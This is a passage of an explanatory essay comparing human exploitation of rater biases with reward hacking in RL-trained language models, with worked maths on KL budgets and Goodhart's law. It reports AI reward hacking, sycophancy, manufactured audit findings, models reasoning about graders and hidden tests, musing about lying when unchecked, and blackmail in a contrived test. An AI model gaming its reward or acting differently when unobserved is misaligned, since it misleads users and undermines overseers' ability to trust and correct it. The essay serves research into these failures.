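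An ETS experiment from the same year had suggested that e-rater was fairly robust, because replacing words with longer and rarer ones raised scores only modestly. But as Perelman points out, the researchers replaced just 5 percent of the words, so the experiment gave little indication of how larger changes would affect scores. Its result doesn't conflict with BABEL's, since BABEL filled whole essays with such words and also added length.

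ETS researchers later built a detector for BABEL essays. Perelman objected that students couldn't run the generator in an exam room but could easily memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs. Some students seem to have been doing something similar already. On one of the two GRE tasks, e-rater scored essays from mainland China about 0.6 standard deviations higher than human raters did. Other ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there had students memorize long, well-formed passages, which human raters would mark down as slightly off topic. Perelman's further explanation is that e-rater overlooks many errors with "a" and "the".

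The rater was a machine in all of these cases. Nobody who read an essay about pendulums and remuneration would give it a 6, so e-rater's failures don't show how far people can exploit a human rater's biases. Perelman's 16 students are better evidence of that, though they are far fewer and less well documented.

### Selection without intent

Coaches and template writers set out to raise scores, but a population can also move toward whatever its raters reward without anyone trying. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that this has happened to research methods. It requires that methods vary, that the differences affect who gets hired, and that younger scientists copy the methods of those who succeed. A field's methods can then deteriorate even if every scientist in it acts in good faith. In the researchers' simulation nobody cheats, but laboratories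 that publish more have their methods copied more often, so methods get worse and false discoveries multiply. Replication studies slow the decline but don't stop it.

Selection works faster when a habit helps more and when people copy more often. Suppose scientists with a certain habit are 20 percent more likely to be copied in each round. The ratio of those with the habit to those without it then grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, and a habit that starts with 1 percent of the population takes about 25 rounds to reach half. If the habit doubles the chance of being copied, it takes seven. A round takes years when methods pass from supervisors to students who later start their own laboratories, but minutes when someone copies the phrasing of a successful abstract.

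Smaldino and McElreath's main empirical case is statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect. Small studies have low power, but they are cheap, so a scientist can run many of them and publish the positive results. Across 44 reviews of the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011, average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, and it did not rise despite decades of complaints. This only partly fits their argument, because power could have fallen much closer to 0.05, the rate at which even a useless test gives a positive result under the usual threshold. The lack of change could reflect selection for cheap studies, or it could reflect habit. The researchers call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

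The language of abstracts has changed much more. Vinkers and colleagues (2015), whose count Smaldino and McElreath cite, found that "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 2,500 percent more frequent in biomedical abstracts between 1974 and 2014. Later counts used a list of 139 promotional adjectives. In 1985, 72 percent of the abstracts of successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) contained at least one of them, and by 2020, 97 percent did, according to *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Successful National Institutes of Health Grant Applications*. Adjectives overall became no more common, so promotional ones replaced others.

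The 97 percent figure shows that almost every applicant used at least one such word, but it doesn't show full exploitation, because individual words could still be used more often. In 2.4 million abstracts of published NIH-funded research, *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications of National Institutes of Health–Funded Research* found that use of "novel" had increased by 803 percent since 1985, or by 524 uses per million words. At the average length of about 190 words, that is a rise from roughly one use in 80 abstracts to one in nine, so most abstracts still did not contain the word after 35 years of growth.

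The list exaggerates the trend because the researchers included only adjectives whose frequency in the grant summaries had changed significantly, which left out promotional words that had held steady. The pattern is weaker in a different set of texts. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* found that 87 of the 139 words had become more common and 40 less common, although the average number per abstract rose from 1.1 to 2.6.

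These counts don't show that reviewers favor the words. Smaldino and McElreath consider pressure to stand out the only plausible explanation, since scientists can hardly have become 25 times more innovative. But a word could also spread through fashion, without helping the people who use it. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing rejected applications with successful ones, or having reviewers score the same proposal with and without the adjectives.

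### Competition between advisors

Competition can make people exaggerate more than they would if judged alone. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had participants sell advice, either in competition with other advisors or paired with a single customer. Overconfidence helped the advisors sell, and they were overconfident in both settings, but more so when they had to compete.

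In Moore's research, volunteers earned money by guessing people's weight from photographs, according to a New Scientist report reposted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other people after seeing how confident each one was. They preferred confident advisors and were willing to overlook a poor record.

An advisor alone with a customer only has to seem worth the price, but one with three rivals has to seem surer than they do. Because the rivals face the same pressure, the confidence needed to win a sale rises even though nobody's guesses have improved. Buyers could have stopped this by punishing confident mistakes, but the advisors remained overconfident even though buyers had eight rounds to learn to do so. Over a career, the same pressure can determine who stays in a profession, which is one reason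 experienced persuaders are a harder benchmark for AI than ordinary volunteers.

### What brings people close to the limit

People come closest to exploiting a bias fully when they know how the scoring works, get results quickly, have many competitors and can easily copy a successful method. Template users had most of these advantages. They knew roughly what the scorer counted, could retake the test, and could download the work of whoever had done best. When Perelman tested BABEL, he knew how the scoring worked and got results quickly, and the program let him make each new attempt with almost no effort.

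A single missing condition can greatly slow exploitation. The experts who tried to fool e-rater knew how it scored essays but couldn't learn from the results, and they mostly gained a point or so. Scientists have many rivals and can easily copy an adjective, but reviewers rarely explain which words helped, and the change in the wording of abstracts took decades.

Experiments that give isolated people one attempt at an unexplained task therefore can't show what happens in an exam with a coaching industry around it. Test takers in such an exam may already gain most of what a person can from the raters' biases. They are also limited by how much they can physically write in the time allowed, which coaching hardly changes. In a Kaplan survey from the first months of the SAT essay, more than a quarter of test takers said they had run out of time. The longest essay in the College Board's sample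 had 619 words, while nearly all of BABEL's top-scoring essays had at least 950.

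## How does policy optimization search for higher ratings?

BABEL let Perelman produce new essays with almost no effort, but he still had to work out which changes would raise the score. Policy optimization automates that too. It samples several outputs, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable, repeating this cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

### One training step

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. For each of the run's 100 updates, the algorithm drew 16 questions and sampled eight answers to each, for a total of 12,800 answers.

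The algorithm is a close relative of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the usual method when a computer can check the answers. It compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of the eight are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. RLHF can use the same step, with a reward model's score in place of the answer key.

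Because the adjustment follows a gradient, people sometimes assume that the algorithm calculates how the rating would respond to a slightly longer answer and then lengthens the answer. But the gradient runs through the policy's own probabilities, not through the rater:

change in parameters ∝ average of [advantage × gradient of ln π(answer | question)]

Policy optimization is trial and error on a very large scale. The gradient of ln π gives the direction to move the parameters to make a particular answer more probable. The size of the advantage sets how far to move, and its sign sets whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The rating enters only as a number, so the update works the same way whether the number comes from a person, a program or a random number generator.

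In a toy project described in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) asked the model to name its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer, gave it no criteria, and trained it on that number. Each run used 2,400 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. The 60 runs started from the same model but produced very different behavior. In one, the policy began writing "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". Even runs that differed only in their random sampling diverged, so chance can determine which exploit a policy learns.

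### Where the search leads

The training objective is the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. At its maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That is true only if

reward − (1/β) × ln(new probability / old probability)

has the same value for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives the optimal policy:

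π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is the starting distribution reweighted by reward. If one answer scores one unit higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e^β times what it was under π₀.

Suppose 20 percent of the starting policy's answers flatter the user, and those answers score one unit higher than the rest. The odds of flattery start at 0.25. At β = 1 they grow by a factor of 2.7 to 0.68, a share of 40 percent. At β = 3 they grow by a factor of 20 to about 5, a share of 83 percent. Even then, the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.9 nats.

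In the usual reward model, a one-unit gap in favor of the flattering answer means that raters prefer it 73 percent of the time, or at odds of 2.7 to 1. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by the raters' odds raised to the power β, so at β = 1 it multiplies them by 2.7. The same calculation applies to a mild preference for length. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, their odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 10, the odds of a long answer grow by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If 20 percent of answers were long at the start, 94 percent would be long at the optimum.

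Shapira and colleagues use the optimal policy to derive an exact condition for when a behavior becomes more common:

change in behavior = Cov(behavior, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers, and the behavior grows exactly when it is positive. Under weak pressure, this means a behavior grows if it correlates with higher reward. Under stronger pressure, that simpler rule can fail. Suppose 95 percent of flattering answers are clumsy and score half a unit below plain ones, while the other 5 percent are skillful and score four units above. Flattering answers then score about 0.28 units below plain ones on average. At β = 0.1, their share falls from 20 percent to 19.7, but at β = 1 it rises to 45 percent, and most of them are skillful.

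Most studies of human raters report an average effect, which in this example would wrongly predict the direction in which the policy moves. The trainee teachers who marked long essays down on average, for instance, might still have given a few of them very high scores, and a policy trained on their ratings could move toward writing essays like those few.

Best-of-n, drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, has a similar effect without any training. In the simple example, the best of eight answers is flattering unless all eight are plain, so the share of flattering answers is 1 − 0.8⁸, again 83 percent. But best-of-n depends only on how the answers rank, so the share would be the same if flattery scored just a hundredth of a unit higher.

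### Behavior that nobody meant to reward

The condition holds whether or not anyone meant to reward the behavior. Soubki and colleagues derived a similar covariance rule for a single training step and found that it was the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait's average. The equation also applies to research habits that spread because successful laboratories have them.

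The researchers tested the rule in an arithmetic run where each prompt included another person's suggested answer. They varied how often the suggestions were right and rewarded the model only for correctness. The model ended up following almost every suggestion, including wrong ones, when at least half of the suggestions in training were right, but not when a quarter or fewer were. With four options, a random suggestion is right a quarter of the time, so the model came to rely on suggestions only where they were better than chance. The sum of the covariances over the run predicted the change in how often the model followed suggestions to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means always.

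The suggestion was a proxy for the right answer, and training reinforced the proxy even though no rater liked being agreed with. An increase in flattery during training therefore does not by itself show that raters prefer flattery. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This method could help separate such causes.

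### A person and a policy compared

The table compares the human performers in the experiments on learning, honesty and coaching with the policies trained by Soubki and colleagues and by Zhong. Both training runs were small, and commercial ones are likely to use many more attempts.

| | Human performer | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One or two sittings of an exam; 36 rounds of the planning game; 38 BABEL essays | 12,800 answers (Soubki and colleagues); 38,400 answers (Zhong) |
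| Feedback per attempt | One score for the whole performance, often late; sometimes none | One score for the whole output, plus the scores of 7 or 15 other answers to the same prompt |
| Cost of trying variants | Time, effort, fees, and the risk of a bad result that counts | Computing time, which the developer pays for |
| Honesty costs | Large: people who rolled dice in private gave up about three quarters of the possible gain | Whatever honest habits the starting policy has, which the KL penalty partly protects |
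| Sharing of what is learned | Through coaches, templates and imitation, over months or decades | Immediate, because the same parameters produce every answer |
| Mental model of the rater | Usual, but often wrong | Not needed; some models now have one, which can also be wrong |
| Does the rater grow wise? | Sometimes: readers recognize a template after seeing it several times | Rarely during a run, because the reward model usually stays fixed; developers can change it between runs |

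A single score gives a policy little more information than it gives a student. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that the algorithm applies the same advantage to the whole output, so nothing indicates which step earned it. The policy has an edge over the student because it learns from more comparisons.

Suppose a feature raises the score by a tenth of a standard deviation, and half of all attempts have it. After 36 attempts, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 0.33, which is too large to detect the effect reliably. After 12,800 attempts, the standard error is about 0.018, and the effect is more than five times as large. This calculation is simplified, because in a real run the policy changes as it learns, but small consistent effects add up over many updates while random errors tend to cancel. Human studies are therefore especially likely to understate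 the exploitation of weak biases, which people have too few attempts to notice.

An Anthropic project shows how developers can respond once they see an exploit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. When the reward was a score for how concerning the findings were, the policy learned to manufacture alarming ones. A simple pass-or-fail reward led it to state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which was harder to exploit. They also added models with no hidden bad behavior, which kept false alarms rare.

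### What the search cannot reach

Training can't reinforce an output that the policy never produces. A habit that appears in 1 percent of answers would appear about 128 times in 12,800 samples if its frequency stayed constant. One that appears once in a million answers would have about a 1 percent chance of appearing even once. The exponential formula gives the rarer habit some weight, but a real training run may never sample it.

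Another limit of training with an answer key is that the algorithm learns nothing from a question when all the answers in a group are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that this happens on the problems that most need new ways of reasoning.

These limits matter less for exploiting rater biases than for training on mathematics. A reward model usually gives different scores to different answers, so most groups of samples provide some signal. Ordinary answers already vary in length and confidence. After an update toward longer answers, the next samples are longer on average, and repeated updates gradually make answers that were once extremely rare likely enough to sample. A trick that works only when complete, such as a memorized template, can't be learned gradually in this way.

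Researchers disagree about how far training can take a model beyond its starting point, and they often compare success in one try with success in many. If training only makes existing solutions more probable, the starting model should catch up with the trained one given enough tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a result of this kind for a 14-billion-parameter model. Training made the model more reliable and less varied. It raised success in one try by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

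Reweighting can still do more than favor whatever was already likely, because a few different word choices, some seemingly trivial, can redirect the rest of a solution. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose success on 120 hard competition problems rose from 10 to 19 percent with training. They let the starting model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens (words or parts of words) differed. This changed about 4 percent of positions and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. Sampling more heavily from the solutions that the starting model already favored brought no consistent gain on these problems.

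The best evidence for new behavior comes from a puzzle in which a model shortens strings of letters by applying fixed rules. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, made the harder problems too long to solve one rule at a time. The starting model solved no problems at the two highest difficulty levels, even with 1,024 tries at each problem. After training, the model could solve such problems within 16 tries because it had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. These combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 updates and became more common than single-rule steps at about 12,500. The central result also held for a pretrained language model that simplified logic circuits. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that training combines simple skills into solutions the starting model lacked.

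These findings are compatible. In the puzzle, the new steps consisted of rules the model already knew, and they became common only after thousands of updates. Short runs may mostly reweight existing behavior, while long runs can also combine it in new ways. A model can exploit a preference for length or confidence through reweighting alone, so this debate matters more for elaborate tricks that no human performer has tried.

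Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with a method that imitates successful outputs. Imitation copied everything in a successful output, including invalid steps that had contributed nothing. GRPO made a step more common only if it appeared more often in successes than in failures on the same problem. Students who memorize a high-scoring essay, or scientists who borrow the wording of a successful abstract, are closer to imitation. They rarely see the failed essays or abstracts that used the same phrases, so they can't tell which phrases helped.

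### What the KL penalty holds in place

Developers set the strength of the KL penalty and can leave it out, as Soubki and colleagues did in a simulation. Without it, the objective is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answers, however rare they were at the start. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does. A stronger penalty slows this movement, so the policy may need more updates to reach the same reward.

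The penalty also measures distance only from the starting policy, which may already have absorbed exploits from an earlier model. Developers usually prepare that policy by training it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and another model often writes the examples. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced the date confusion of Google's Gemini, and its tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test, largely to the model that had written its examples. Replacing that model as the writer for a small set of prompts removed both unwanted traits, but dropping the same prompts did not.

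If excess length or confidence spreads the same way, a new model could inherit it from a predecessor that learned it from biased ratings. The KL divergence would be zero at the start of the new run, and the penalty would then help preserve the inherited tendency.

### Models that reason about the grader

People can act on a tip, which gives them a clear advantage over blind trial and error. Rackleff's group started writing more without any practice essays, whereas a policy with no representation of its rater has to produce a longer answer by chance before it can learn to write more. Recent models have narrowed this gap because they sometimes reason about how someone will score them.

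OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked this reasoning through part of the training of the company's o3 model. In tests of whether the model would misbehave, the share of transcripts in which it said it was being tested in this way rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this stage of training included no such tests. The model also reasoned more about rewards and hidden checks, and sometimes searched its environment for a grader. Its guesses about how it was being rated were not always right, just as some job applicants imagined a cleverer scoring rule than the real one.

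In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research found that the model occasionally considers, without being prompted, that training might reinforce whatever it does now, and takes this into account when deciding how to act. They suspect that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning.

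A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards can deliberately produce an answer that random sampling would almost never yield, and if the answer scores well, training can make it common. But a model could also avoid flattering a user because it expects training to reinforce flattery. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, though Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

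Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more likely to follow its grader's preferences. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that teaches a model what its grader and another authority each prefer, then measures whose preferences it follows. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect that the original researchers had reported.

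Reasoning about oversight can also restrain a model, much as fear of exposure restrains people. In one transcript from the OpenAI study, the model wrote about breaking a rule against using code, then added that someone might be monitoring it and that it had better obey. In another, it wrote that it could lie because nobody seemed able to check, then expressed concern about a hidden evaluation. Such restraint depends on the model's estimate of whether anyone is watching, whereas many people in the dice experiments held back even when nobody could know what they had rolled.

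## What happens to a proxy far outside the human range?

Studies of people report displacement in standard deviations, while developers measure a policy's movement in nats. Comparing the two requires a conversion, which is simple if ratings follow a bell curve.

### Putting people and policies on one scale

Suppose the ratings of a policy's outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and training slides the whole curve up by d. If x is an output's rating relative to the old average, the output becomes e^(dx − d²/2) times as probable. The KL divergence is the average of that exponent over the new outputs, whose ratings average d:

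KL divergence = d × d − d²/2 = d²/2

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that a budget of K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Reweighting outputs exponentially by reward reaches this limit because it shifts the bell curve without changing its width. No other method can raise the average by the same amount with a smaller budget.

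A group of people also produces a distribution of ratings, so the same formula gives the smallest KL divergence that could account for a shift in the average rating.

| Change | Shift in the average (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants compared with non-applicants, on conscientiousness | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| People told to fake a personality test, compared with their honest answers | 0.7 | 0.25 |
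| SAT students who gain three points after coaching | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Best of 16 outputs | 1.8 | at most 1.8 |
| Best of 60,000 outputs | 4.3 | at most 10 |
| Policy reweighted with a budget of 10 nats | 4.5 | 10 |

The shift in the average grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so 10 nats is about 100 times the applicants' figure but moves the average only ten times as far. The three-point gain is a rough estimate for the students Perelman coached. If it is right, intensive coaching can shift the average about as far as picking the best of 16 outputs does.

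The KL divergences for best-of-n come from the standard formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula gives an upper limit, although many papers had assumed it was exact. If a model gives one good and one bad answer equally often, best-of-n can at most eliminate the bad one, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 12.8 nats for n = 1,000,000. The formula is accurate when the model rarely produces the same answer twice, as with long texts.

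A policy can also increase its KL divergence without raising its rating, for instance by switching to phrasings that are no better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. The conversion therefore gives the largest shift that a KL budget allows, and a training run may achieve much less.

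### The SAT essay with a budget of 10 nats

Applying a budget of 10 nats to the SAT essay shows how far a slope measured in humans can be trusted. The budget is only illustrative. Picking the best of 60,000 outputs uses about 10 nats, and real training runs may use much less or much more.

If length and score are jointly normal, with the correlation of 0.62 that Kobrin and colleagues measured, a policy trained to raise the score would raise it by 4.47 standard deviations and length by 0.62 times as much, or 2.8 standard deviations. That would add 226 words and take the average essay from 290 words to 516. On a bell curve only about 3 students in 1,000 would write that much, but the longest essay in the sample had 619 words, so the new average is still within the human range.

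The predicted score is not. It comes to 7.1 + 4.47 × 1.7 = 14.7, on a scale that ends at 12.

The prediction fails because it extends a relationship measured mostly on ordinary essays to extreme ones. A perfect score is only 2.9 standard deviations above the average, and under the same assumptions the policy's average would reach it after about 4.2 nats. The readers would be unable to give higher scores for the remaining 5.8 nats.

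Extrapolation is unsafe even when it predicts a possible score. If the policy used all 10 nats to increase length, its essays would average 654 words, and the measured slope would predict a score of 11.8. The scale allows that score, but no essay in the sample was that long, so the data provide no evidence for the prediction.

A reward model trained on the readers' choices has no maximum score, so it might keep giving higher scores to longer essays after the readers themselves had stopped. Whether the essays would still be getting better depends on how the proxy is related to quality.

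### Why an imperfect proxy can keep working

The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975 about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, only some of which make quality fall.

The mildest form of Goodhart's law is *regressional* Goodhart, which occurs whenever the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but a team that drafts this way gets less skill than the players' heights would suggest.

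Suppose the proxy is quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that any gain in the proxy then divides between the two in proportion to their variances:

quality gained = proxy gained × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If both variances are 1, quality rises by half as much as the proxy. Half a nat raises the proxy by 1.4 and quality by 0.7. Two nats double both gains, and 8 nats double them again. Each further unit of quality takes more nats than the last, but quality never falls.

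Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that quality still rises without limit even when it is correlated with the error, provided that quality varies more than the error does. As long as the variables are jointly normal, quality falls only if it was negatively correlated with the proxy from the start.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between proxy and quality weakens among the top-scoring outputs even as quality rises, which they call *benign* Goodhart. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 among all outputs but only about 0.2 among those whose proxy is more than four standard deviations above average. A developer who found such a weak correlation among these outputs might conclude that training had gone wrong, even though quality was at its highest.

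Two more mechanisms apply to rater bias. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and quality are correlated because something else causes both, so raising the proxy alone, as padding does, leaves quality unchanged. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, with the reward rising faster than quality. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the performer deliberately manipulates the proxy, as Perelman did with BABEL.

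### A relationship that bends

Quality can rise and then fall only if its relationship to the proxy changes as optimization continues. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization pushes outputs into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 2.72 meters because of a pituitary disorder, so a basketball scout who kept selecting for greater height would eventually be selecting for illness.

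A small example shows how well a bend can hide. Let x be the length of an answer in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that

quality = x − x²/6

Quality rises with length x until x = 3, then falls. Among ordinary answers, length and quality correlate at 0.97, so a reward model that learned a straight line would look excellent on those answers. If a policy trained on that reward model shifts the average length by d, average quality changes by d − d²/6.

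| KL divergence (nats) | Shift in length | Gain predicted by the straight line | Actual gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Researchers who studied people with a displacement of 0.45 would find the straight line almost right, but at 10 nats it overstates the gain by a factor of four. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply.

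Adding claims to an answer can improve it at first and later make it worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers grew longer during training as they satisfied more of the rubric items that check whether something is present. Longer answers contain more claims, any of which may be wrong. Suppose a correct claim adds one point of quality and a wrong one subtracts four. Another claim then improves the answer on average only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be correct. A rater who checks only that the claim is present gives credit either way, so the policy keeps adding claims after they have started to do harm. The paper's data are correlational, and the researchers do not say that length caused the errors.

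### Errors that are rare but enormous

Quality can also fall without any bend if the reward model occasionally makes a huge mistake. Suppose quality follows a standard bell curve and the reward equals quality for 999 outputs in 1,000. The remaining output, chosen at random, gets 10 extra points. A developer then keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds some threshold.

| Threshold | Share of outputs kept | KL divergence (nats) | Average quality |
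|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 6.9 | 0.1 |

At low thresholds, the glitches have little effect because good outputs greatly outnumber them. Above a threshold of 4, good outputs are so rare that nearly all the remaining outputs are glitches, and average quality is almost back to its starting level.

If every glitch adds exactly 10 points, quality starts to rise again as the threshold nears 10, because an output with a glitch must then also be fairly good to exceed the threshold. This doesn't happen when errors are *heavy-tailed*, because there is always a rarer and larger error to find. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

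Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors in the reward. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. If a policy produces one of these in every 1,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 1.5 points, while its KL divergence from the original policy rises by only 0.013 nats. With errors above a million, produced once in a million answers, the same gain adds less than 0.00003 nats. The average reward can therefore rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero and quality stays at its starting level. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, producing one above 1,000 in every 1,000 answers would add about 500 nats.

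Quality can end up even lower if the largest errors occur mainly in bad outputs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form with heavy-tailed errors that are larger when quality is low. In one version, doubling an already high threshold cuts the remaining quality to a quarter.

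These results show that such policies exist, but training can find them only if it samples the rare outputs they depend on. Kwa and colleagues also note that many other kinds of policy score well, and that a bounded reward would rule out the harmful ones.

The researchers looked for heavy tails in existing reward models and found little sign of them. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave 16,000 texts from a Llama model scores that roughly followed a bell curve. When the researchers searched directly for high-scoring strings of text, the best one they found scored only about two points above average. Producing it in 1 percent of answers would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02. A better search might turn up larger errors, but for reward models like this one, a bend is the more likely cause of a decline.

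### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the whole curve carefully, using language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Having people judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labeled by the large one. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the large model's score.

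That score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' own scores went on rising. For best-of-n with a KL divergence of K, a simple formula described the true gain well:

gain = a√K − bK

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The small example with a bend has the same form, since d − d²/6 equals √(2K) − K/3 when d = √(2K). The match doesn't prove that a bend caused the decline, but Gao and colleagues also consider extremal Goodhart the main cause. They suggest answer length as a possible example and report that in other experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

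In this formula, the gain peaks at K = (a/2b)² and returns to zero at four times that value. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was √K × (a − b ln √K), which also rises and then falls but bends more gradually.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit, and the decline in true quality was less severe with them. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between the reward and true quality. A more capable policy therefore does not necessarily exploit the reward more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward, and some recent models do reason about their graders.

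KL penalties didn't help much either. They stopped the policy earlier, but at any given KL divergence, true quality was no higher than without a penalty.

The experiment measures how far a policy exploits the mistakes a small reward model makes in copying a large one. The large model was trained on human comparisons, so the experiment counts any bias that model learned from people as quality. If human raters prefer answers that are too long, a policy could exploit that preference without any decline in these curves. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

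Later work found similar declines in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before such a method finishes its first pass through the training data.

### How far the data can justify going

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better results, but they had no formula for how much better. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve, and a developer learns about them only through M comparisons. Those comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve lies, on average, no more than √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Including the limit from the KL budget K, and ignoring constants, this gives

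attainable gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

Either the KL budget or the amount of comparison data limits the gain, whichever allows less. Even with an unlimited KL budget, the limit is about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 5.2 with 300,000, so collecting 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third. Both figures assume that every compared answer is relevant to the prompt, and they are lower if only some are.

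The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest true reward for each. The peak gain rose almost exactly in line with √ln M. For the smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99 percent of the variation in peak gain, but ln M fitted nearly as well and the test could not distinguish the two. For the larger reward models, √ln M fitted significantly better. When the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels, the fit became only slightly looser.

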